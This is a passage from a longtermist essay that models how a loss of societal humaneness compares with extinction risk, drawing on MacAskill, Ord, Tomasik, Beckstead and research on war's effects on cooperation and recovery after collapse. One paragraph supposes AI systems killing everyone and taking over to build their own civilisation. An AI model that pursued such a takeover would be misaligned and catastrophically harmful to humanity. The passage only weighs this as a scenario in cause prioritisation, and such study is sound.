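They call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact and the part after it the trajectory impact. In this model, *K* is *pS* + (1 − *p*)*D*. For example, a programme might cut the risk of extinction, the only catastrophe counted here, from 20% to 19% and raise *h* from 0.7 to 0.72. If *p* is 0.5, its existential impact is about 0.48 points and its trajectory impact about 0.53. Someone following maxipok would count only the existential impact, which is less than half of the benefit.

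Maxipok can also favour an action that makes things worse. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, terrorists may soon be able to make a weapon that would kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. Compared with a future in which survival is certain and nobody has given up any freedom, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

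#### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would still work well if nearly every possible future were either very good or almost worthless. Bostrom, replying to Beckstead, wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely outcomes fall sharply into these two groups. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it for two main reasons.

The first reason is that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If some use their resources well and others don't, the value of the whole depends on how much each group controls. A slightly more humane civilisation might leave humane groups with 40% of the galaxies instead of 30%, which would be an enormous improvement even though it wouldn't avert a catastrophe. The second reason is that someone who is unsure where the line between good and worthless futures falls should expect gradual improvements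 to help, as with the unknown threshold of humaneness.

Even if there is a limit to how good a future can be, Dichotomy may not follow, because there may be no limit to how bad a future can be. A hundred billion free and happy people living in peace on a restored Earth might already be close to the upper limit, so most civilisations that survive might get there. But a hell ten times as large seems far worse, even to someone who doubts that a paradise ten times as large is much better.

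About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so on this view even a tiny chance that someone would fill them with suffering could outweigh all the good that civilisation might achieve. MacAskill and Assadi note that survival might then be bad on average. Humaneness would matter much more, mainly because it could prevent cruelty on a vast scale.

#### Comparing the stakes

If the risk of extinction is 20% and *p* is 0.5, the fall in *h* from 0.7 to 0.5 does as much damage in the model as raising that risk by about 11 percentage points. The figure is about 5 points if *p* is 0.1 and 15 if *p* is 0.9. A large loss of humaneness can therefore be comparable to a serious risk of extinction, even if a singleton is unlikely.

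MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, gives an example that makes a stronger case for improving the future. If we have an 80% chance of surviving this century but can expect a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one, eliminating the risk of not surviving would gain 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible, without reducing that risk, would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

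MacAskill's ratio depends on the future being so poor by default. With the same chance of survival, the ratio in the model here is only about 4.4, because the future is already worth almost half as much as the best one. Humaneness alone also cannot make the future perfect. Raising *h* from 0.7 to 1 gains 7.8 points, less than the 9.55 points gained by eliminating the 20% risk of extinction. Someone who agrees with MacAskill that the future will probably fall far short of the best one might therefore conclude that wisdom, imagination or better institutions matter more than humaneness.

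MacAskill adds that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be uncoordinated or badly run. Suppose such worlds have an *h* of 0.3. Their futures are worth 34.75 on average when *p* is 0.5, about 27% less than if *h* were 0.7. Preventing extinction in such a world is still extremely valuable, but less so than in a typical world.

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance of another species building a civilisation. If none did, aliens might have about an even chance of eventually settling our part of the universe. Together these guesses suggest a 75% chance that somebody would replace us. If the replacements did as well as we would have, preventing extinction would be worth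 only a quarter as much. The fall in *h* from 0.7 to 0.5 would then be as bad as adding about 44 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

These guesses are very uncertain. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik puts the chance that another species would replace us and colonise space at only about 10%. If we keep MacAskill's guess about aliens, Tomasik's figure lowers the equivalent from 44 percentage points to about 24.

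Replacement matters even more for judging an AI takeover. AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own, so someone who thinks takeover would be terrible for the long run must believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill points out that this is a judgement about trajectories, so anyone who makes it cannot consistently insist that only extinction has predictable long-run effects.

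The two kinds of work also overlap. As Peter Wildeford argued in *Discussion Thread* (2025), a forum debate about whether to prioritise preventing extinction, much global catastrophic risk does not come from extinction. Preventing a catastrophe that would leave survivors can protect both people's lives and their society's humaneness.

#### Would the improvement have happened anyway?

In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents the future as a curve showing how good things are at each moment, with the area under the curve as the future's total value. Making every future moment better by the same proportion, which he calls an enhancement, multiplies that area. Reducing near-term extinction risk multiplies the expected area in the same way. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 81/80, a gain of 1.25%. In the model here,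 with *p* at 0.5, raising *h* by about 0.018 does as much good.

However, an improvement is an enhancement only if it would otherwise never have happened. If people would have abolished some cruelty 50 years later anyway, abolishing it now spares its victims but does not make the distant future better. Ord uses "advancement" for a change that brings all progress forward. In a future that lasts a million years and stays at a high, steady level of value for most of that time, an advancement of one year is about as good as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. Even an advancement of 50 years is only as good as improving it by about one part in 20,000.

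Extinction passes this test more easily, because it can't be undone. Many moral reforms might fail it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that societies which include many people in government can keep innovating, while those that let a small group exploit the rest eventually fall behind. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay notes that, if this is right, fairly inclusive societies will tend to control the long-run future whatever we do.

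The timing of a reform matters much more if values are about to become permanent. Suppose people would abolish a cruelty in 50 years, but a singleton will form in 20 and keep whatever practices it finds. Abolishing the cruelty now would then change every later century, so a reform that would otherwise have been a small advancement becomes an enhancement. Ord thinks improving values before a lock-in is among the best candidates for a lasting benefit. The importance of humaneness therefore depends on when the future's course becomes fixed, as well as on what fixes it.

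When our efforts might not matter, we can multiply their apparent benefit by the chance that they do. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik does this for attempts to avoid an AI arms race through compromise, and puts the chance that success depends on what we do above one third. If the same chance applied to humaneness, an effort that appeared to save 6.5 points would save a little over 2 on average.

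#### Whether anyone can do it

High stakes do not show where an extra year of work or an extra million dollars would do the most good. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against concentrating on better futures is that they may be hard to bring about. We know roughly how to watch for asteroids, but much less about how to make a civilisation permanently kinder. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) conclude that improving the future deserves a priority comparable to survival, not a clearly higher one.

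MacAskill and Assadi suggest paying attention to any event if the decisions around it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the model here, with *p* at 0.5, a change in *h* of only about 0.0015 is enough, or 0.005 if founders get just a quarter of their humaneness from society. A constitutional convention or a law on how to treat digital minds might well have an effect of that size. One person's efforts to spread kindness are much less likely to, though they could still do some good.

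### Mixed futures and several decisive moments

The model allows only a singleton or an evolutionary future, but the world could get some of each. A single authority might govern half of the settled universe while competition shaped the rest, or it might rule for a tenth of history and then collapse. If the parts do not affect one another, the calculation hardly changes. A singleton certain to govern half of everything gives the same expected loss, 6.5 points, as one with a 50% chance of governing everything. But they might well interact. Competitors could invade the authority's territory, for instance, or the authority could become harsher because it feared them.

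The order of events also matters. If competition came first and removed half of the difference between a humane and a less humane society, the fall in *h* would cause a loss of 6 points under the singleton instead of 12, and the expected loss at *p* = 0.5 would be 3.5 points.

There may also be several decisive moments rather than one. MacAskill and Assadi mention the goals given to the first AI systems of human-level ability, the form of the first global governing body, the legal treatment of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. If each of these had an equal and independent effect, a lapse into barbarity that lasted through only one of them would do a quarter of the damage of a lapse that lasted through all four. But if the people who won control of the first decision also made the others, a brief lapse at the start could do nearly all of that damage.

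Two societies with the same humaneness, *h*, could found very different singletons. One might be gentle with its citizens but ruthless towards foreigners and animals, while the other treats everyone moderately well. Concern for outsiders probably deserves more weight than an average would give it.

The model also counts only the value of outcomes. Ord acknowledges that his similar framework does not cover parts of morality that do not depend on value, such as personal freedoms or rules that nobody may break. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong has a reason to oppose it even if *S*′, *D*′ and *p*′ are all zero in the long run.

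## What war and collapse would do to humaneness

The model so far has simply assumed that humaneness falls. The most obvious cause of a sudden fall is a catastrophe that most people survive, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and such events seem much more likely than extinction. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a 2008 survey that asked experts how likely various disasters were before 2100. Their median guesses included these:

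| Catastrophe | Kills over a million | Kills over a billion | Kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The figures are old and little more than guesses. But if they are even roughly right, there will probably be survivors, so their society matters a great deal.

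### From disaster to a race for AI

Tomasik argues that a catastrophe could make the far future crueller by making war more likely, since disasters create shortages, refugees and fear. War drives governments to race for any technology that might decide it. If that technology is AGI, each side will build the first version it can get to work, without agreeing with the others on what the AGI should value.

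The loss of compromise matters most to those with little power. If a minority cares strongly about preventing suffering in computer programs and everyone else is indifferent, the minority could probably negotiate some protection for such programs, because the others would give up little by agreeing. If a race decided the outcome instead, the winner would have no need to negotiate with the minority.

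The history of nuclear weapons supports the link between war and arms races. During the Second World War, the United States employed more than 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project and spent about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India sought the bomb after its conflict with China, Pakistan after its 1971 war with India, and Israel while in conflict with its neighbours. War makes governments more willing to spend money and take risks, and it makes cooperation with the enemy very difficult.

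Tomasik's extremely rough estimate is that a future that began with an AGI race might be 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000% worse than one that began cautiously. Suppose a catastrophe raises the chance of a major war by 20 percentage points, and such a war raises the chance of an AGI race by 30 percentage points. The catastrophe then makes a race 6 percentage points more likely. The expected harm is 0.6% of the future's value if a race makes things 10% worse, and 60% if it makes them 1,000% worse. So the argument gives a reason to worry about catastrophes, but the estimate is too rough to show how much.

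The chain has two other weak points. Tomasik expected governments to control the development of AGI. If companies build it instead, market competition could produce a race even in peacetime, and a war would add less to it. The chain also depends on a disaster bad enough to cause a war but mild enough to leave the laboratories running. A disaster that destroyed the chip factories would stop the race, at least for a while.

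Tomasik counts that delay as a possible silver lining, because it might give people longer to think about dangerous technology. However, a poorer world would also have fewer people with the time to think about it. He considers several other possible benefits:

- People who have suffered may care more about suffering. Many of the people Tomasik knows who care most about it have been through trauma or depression.
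- A shared danger can unite enemies. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp came together when they faced problems that neither could solve alone.
- A society that had to rebuild with less oil might be more democratic, if oil wealth helps autocrats to stay in power. Researchers dispute whether it does.

He finds these less convincing than the dangers. Wars usually lead to more wars, and he thinks the Second World War would not have happened without the First. Frightened and hungry people also have less attention to spare for others' suffering, especially that of beings as remote as future computer programs. In 2013 he thought that preventing catastrophes was, on balance, probably good for the long run, but that working directly on international cooperation was better.

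#### Tomasik's change of mind

By July 2015 Tomasik was less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would reduce suffering, because he had come to think that some of them, such as an attack with engineered germs, had a significant chance of killing everyone rather than just causing chaos and conflict. If humanity went extinct, it could not spread suffering through space, so someone who cares only about suffering would have less reason to prevent such catastrophes.

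If a catastrophe would add 10% to all future suffering should civilisation survive, and extinction would mean no future suffering, then the catastrophe increases expected suffering only if its chance of causing extinction is below about 9%. In the 2008 survey, the chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone is a fifth of the chance that it kills over a billion people, while for a natural pandemic it is only a hundredth. These numbers are so uncertain that a conclusion based on them can easily reverse.

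Tomasik therefore stopped supporting efforts to reduce extinction risks, except those from AGI, because an AGI that killed everyone would probably settle space itself and might spread suffering there. But he had already argued that nobody should ever support a catastrophe, even if a calculation favoured one, because so many other people care deeply about preventing it. His change of mind is also no guide for people who value happy lives as well as the absence of suffering, since for them a higher risk of extinction is usually a further reason to prevent catastrophes.

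### Has violence really declined?

The argument that a catastrophe would make society less humane depends on present society being unusually humane. Tomasik relies here on the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* describes six trends towards peace over the past few thousand years. The first governments reduced raiding and feuding. Small territories merged into kingdoms. Reformers abolished slavery and judicial torture in much of the world. The great powers have not fought one another directly since shortly after 1945. Other conflicts became rarer after the Cold War, though Pinker considers that decline less secure. Women, minorities and animals have gained moral consideration.

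Critics such as the statistician Nassim Taleb object that the biggest wars are so rare and irregular that a few decades without one show very little. If wars on the scale of the two world wars broke out at random once every 50 years on average, there would be a 20% chance of having none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. If they broke out once a century on average, the chance would be 44%. The long peace is therefore only weak evidence that the world has become safer.

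The two sides can also disagree about whether to count deaths as a share of the population or in total. Pinker mainly uses the share, which measures how likely any one person is to die violently. But a war that killed 3% of the world's people today would kill about 250 million, more than both world wars together. The average person could therefore be safer than ever even as the worst possible war became much deadlier.

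Whether the long peace was luck matters less for humaneness than for the risk of war. The abolition of slavery and the spread of equal rights are real changes either way. But if the peace was luck, a catastrophe that could reverse them is more likely than the past 80 years suggest. Societies have become more humane to people while doing more harm to animals, which modern farms confine and kill on a scale no earlier society could match.

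Pinker's account also leaves open whether the trends would resume after a collapse. If any large state tends to suppress private violence, such violence would probably fall again once states re-formed. The abolition of slavery and torture might have depended on a particular culture of argument and science, which could be harder to recreate.

### Would humane institutions come back?

Civilisations have often recovered from collapse. Tomasik points out that empires in Egypt and China fell and others took their place, and that the Maya built a civilisation without contact with Africa or Asia. Hanson has estimated that survivors who could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Technology may return more reliably than democracy, because rival states need technology to fight one another and dictatorships can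 use it as well as democracies can.

In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Beckstead thought civilisation would more likely than not recover fully from a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people. But such disasters are so much more likely than extinction that he judged the two to pose roughly equal total threats to humanity's long-run prospects, leaving aside the risks from AI.

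Beckstead's main reason for doubt was that nobody knows quite why democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and women's equality have all advanced within a few centuries. Historians also disagree about whether modern technology was bound to appear. David Christian told Beckstead that people would eventually have learned to use fossil fuels somewhere, and noted that four regions of the world developed along similar lines with little contact. Joel Mokyr thought that without Europe's unusual scientific culture, there would have been no antibiotics or computers anywhere. Beckstead compared our position to owning a sapling without knowing how trees work. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, its owner could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

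Past disasters offer little reassurance. The 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed at most about 5% of the world's people. The Black Death killed 30–60% of Europeans, but that was before rapid progress began. A commenter on GiveWell's post pointed out that the plague helped many survivors. Labour became scarce, so wages rose, peasants could move to find better terms, and serfdom almost disappeared in Western Europe. Beckstead replied that this does not show what a similar shock would do to a society already making rapid progress.

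He also described how the damage might become permanent. If open societies suffered most, authoritarian ones would gain relative power, and a culture hostile to tolerance could spread around the world. Rivalry between states could become more violent while weapons continued to improve. Less wise people under worse governments might then have to make irreversible decisions about AI or genetic engineering.

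In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill warns that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun. He also expects that the survivors' culture would be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas.

#### The case for uncertainty

*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) challenges each of these claims. It describes a scenario in which a country that is losing the race to superintelligence starts a war that turns nuclear. Smoke blocks the sunlight, harvests fail, and the world's population soon falls below a billion.

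The essay first disputes the claim that democracies would suffer most. North America and Europe would be major targets, but so would Russia and China, and smoke would do the most harm in the northern hemisphere. The places likely to do best are far from the targets, near the sea, and able to grow more food than they need. One study that OscarD cites identified Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. These countries are unusually democratic, so democracy might become more common among the survivors. This applies only to disasters that block sunlight, since a pandemic would spare a different set of countries. Australia and New Zealand also have only a little over 30 million people in total, so they might not lead the recovery.

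To estimate how easily democracy would arise again if it disappeared, OscarD had Claude, an AI model, list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it drew on earlier democracies. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times, in ancient Greece and ancient India, and among the Iroquois and the Tlaxcala in the Americas. OscarD concludes that if a few dozen separate societies survived, at least one would probably become somewhat democratic.

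By a rough calculation, if each of 36 societies had a 4 in 74 chance of inventing democracy, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. But this assumes that the societies are independent. Many of the 74 civilisations learned from one another, and the survivors' societies would not be independent either.

OscarD marks this evidence as weak. It is hard to judge how democratic an ancient society was and whether it borrowed the idea. Democracy might also have appeared around the time of industrialisation even if nobody had tried it before, in which case ancient examples are little help in estimating its chances. The survivors would in any case remember modern democracy. If rebuilding took decades or a few centuries, people in a place like New Zealand might well want it back. After thousands of years, that memory would matter much less.

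A single democracy among dozens of dictatorships would not make the world humane unless it came to lead the others. OscarD thinks it might, based on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that inclusive societies eventually pull ahead. But under the same theory, a small ruling group that exploits everyone else can still deliver growth while its economy is far behind the best available technology. Survivors rebuilding from old textbooks would be in that position for a long time, so a dictatorship could industrialise first.

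According to the essay, survivors would probably be about as decent as people are now, though their values would slip somewhat towards the historical average. They would still hold inherited beliefs, such as that slavery is wrong. Looters might do best in the first months, but over several years communities whose members helped one another would probably do better than ruthless loners.

OscarD agrees with MacAskill that the world after a collapse would on average be less democratic than today's, and with Beckstead that recovery is likely. OscarD mainly objects to confidence that values would get worse.

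Both sides doubt that a disaster would teach people to be much more careful. MacAskill notes that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than before COVID-19, and in some ways worse prepared, because the subject has become more political and trust in vaccines seems to have fallen. Beckstead likewise expected people to learn lessons only about the kind of disaster they had suffered.

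### What violence does to survivors

MacAskill expects that survivors would trust and cooperate less, but early research on people who had lived through wars was more hopeful. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies and found that people who had experienced more violence were slightly more cooperative afterwards. They joined more local groups, did more community work, and gave more away in experimental games.

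The overall effect was 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 53rd percentile. But in games with members of their own village or group, people who had experienced more violence were more generous by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. Towards outsiders the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance.

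Studies in Sierra Leone, where a civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002, show this difference. In one experiment, people chose how to divide rewards between themselves and a stranger from either their own village or a distant one. Eight years after experiencing violence, victims were 23 percentage points less likely than others to choose selfishly when the stranger came from their own village, but no more generous to people from far away. In another study, young footballers who had seen more violence shared more with their teammates but not with their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards.

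A much larger review, *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), gives a less hopeful picture. It reanalysed the original data from 172 studies covering more than 50 countries. The table shows some of the results in standard deviations. The right-hand column covers only experiments and studies where exposure to violence was closer to random.

| Outcome | All studies | Studies with stronger designs |
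|---|---|---|
| Joining social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Taking part in politics, apart from voting | 0.06 | 0.04 (could be chance) |
| Hostility to wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Feeling threatened by wartime enemies | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Identifying with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Voting for one's own group | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Violence had no clear effect on voter turnout or on trust in people generally. The increase in joining groups may be smaller than it appears, because journals tend to publish small studies only when they find an effect. After a correction for this, the increase could have been due to chance. The hostility to former enemies remained after the same correction and did not seem to fade with time, although only about a quarter of the studies used data from more than 20 years after the violence.

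Barceló also found little sign that victims became crueller in general. They were not clearly more authoritarian, or more intolerant of groups that had played no part in the war. But *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, which used a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts, found that exposure to armed conflict made men more hostile to minorities and more opposed to settling conflicts peacefully. Exposure did little to increase their social or political participation.

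Even loyalty to one's own group does not always increase during conflict. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, studied Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland by asking for donations to schools and leaving stamped letters in the street to see who would post them. Where there was more conflict, people gave less to the other side's schools and posted fewer of its letters, but were no more helpful to their own side. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, found that when riots broke out in Belfast, donations fell to both sides' schools and to a neutral charity.

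In Tajikistan, where the civil war often set neighbours against each other, people who had experienced violence trusted others in their own village less. Results can be mixed even within one place. *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts* (Vélez, Trujillo and colleagues, 2016) found that farmers in Colombian villages who felt less secure cooperated less but were more trusting and altruistic.

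Natural disasters seem to bring out more kindness, perhaps because there is no enemy to blame. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* reviews earlier research, including a study that found greater trust five years after a tsunami. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, people mostly helped one another, despite widespread media reports of the opposite. Disease might be different, according to the review, since helping a sick person means getting close to them. And survivors of a worldwide disaster could not expect the kind of outside help that people in New Orleans could expect from the rest of a rich country.

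Judging by these findings, a war between nuclear powers would probably leave many survivors more attached to their own side and more hostile to the other, and so less willing to share power with it in a world government. But the effects are small. An increase of 0.07 standard deviations in hostility could not by itself turn a fairly humane society into a barbaric one.

War might still do much more harm than this suggests. Nearly all these studies compare people who suffered more violence with people in the same society who suffered less, so, as Bauer and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot show war's effect on a whole society. British and United Nations troops also helped Sierra Leone recover. The larger danger is probably that a catastrophe would destroy courts, elections and the free press, or bring ruthless people to power. Changes in ordinary people's attitudes might then matter much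 less.

### Whether recovery comes in time

Recovery protects the far future only if it comes before somebody makes the survivors' values permanent. In the model, a fall in humaneness from 0.7 to 0.5 causes a loss of 6.5 points when a singleton and an evolutionary future are equally likely. A 60% chance that humaneness recovers fully before the future's course is fixed reduces the expected loss by 60%, to 2.6 points.

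The chance that humaneness recovers in time depends on how long recovery takes and how long it is until an event fixes the future's course. Suppose recovery takes 100 years on average and is equally likely in any year until it happens. Suppose the event that fixes the future's course is also equally likely in any year until it happens, but has a different average wait.

| Average wait until the course is fixed | Chance that recovery comes first | Expected loss |
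|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 20% | 5.2 |
| 150 years | 60% | 2.6 |
| 900 years | 90% | 0.65 |

A smaller catastrophe could therefore do more lasting harm than a larger one, provided people survive the larger one and recover. A limited war might leave the AI laboratories intact and hurry governments into building AGI while hatred was still fresh, as in Tomasik's chain. A commenter on OscarD's essay argues that even if values would eventually recover, temporarily worse ones could shape the first AGI, which might then lock them in. A complete collapse could delay AGI for centuries, and the survivors might have become humane again by then.

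Delay helps only if humaneness recovers faster than technology. Beckstead saw no particular reason to expect this, because a catastrophe could interrupt moral progress as much as scientific progress. A long period of weakness also gives a dictatorship more time to take hold, and one with surveillance good enough to make its rule permanent could set the future's course long before anybody built an AGI.

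The timing of a war matters especially if lock-in is close, as Forethought thinks it may be. A war just before lock-in would leave almost no time to recover before values became permanent, while a war just after it might not change them.

If competition decides the future instead, even a permanent failure to recover may matter little. In the model, the same fall takes only 1 point off an evolutionary future. The exception is a world with a threshold, like the earlier trading example, where a catastrophe could give cruel agents the advantage and competition would then make the damage worse.

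People can also prepare for recovery. OscarD suggests storing moral and political writing in libraries built to survive a disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would lower *h* from 0.7 to 0.5. Raising the chance of timely recovery from 60% to 70% would then save 0.065 points on average, as much as cutting the chance of the catastrophe from 10% to 7.5%. Nobody knows whether a library could improve the chance of recovery that much, and only prevention would save the people the catastrophe would kill.
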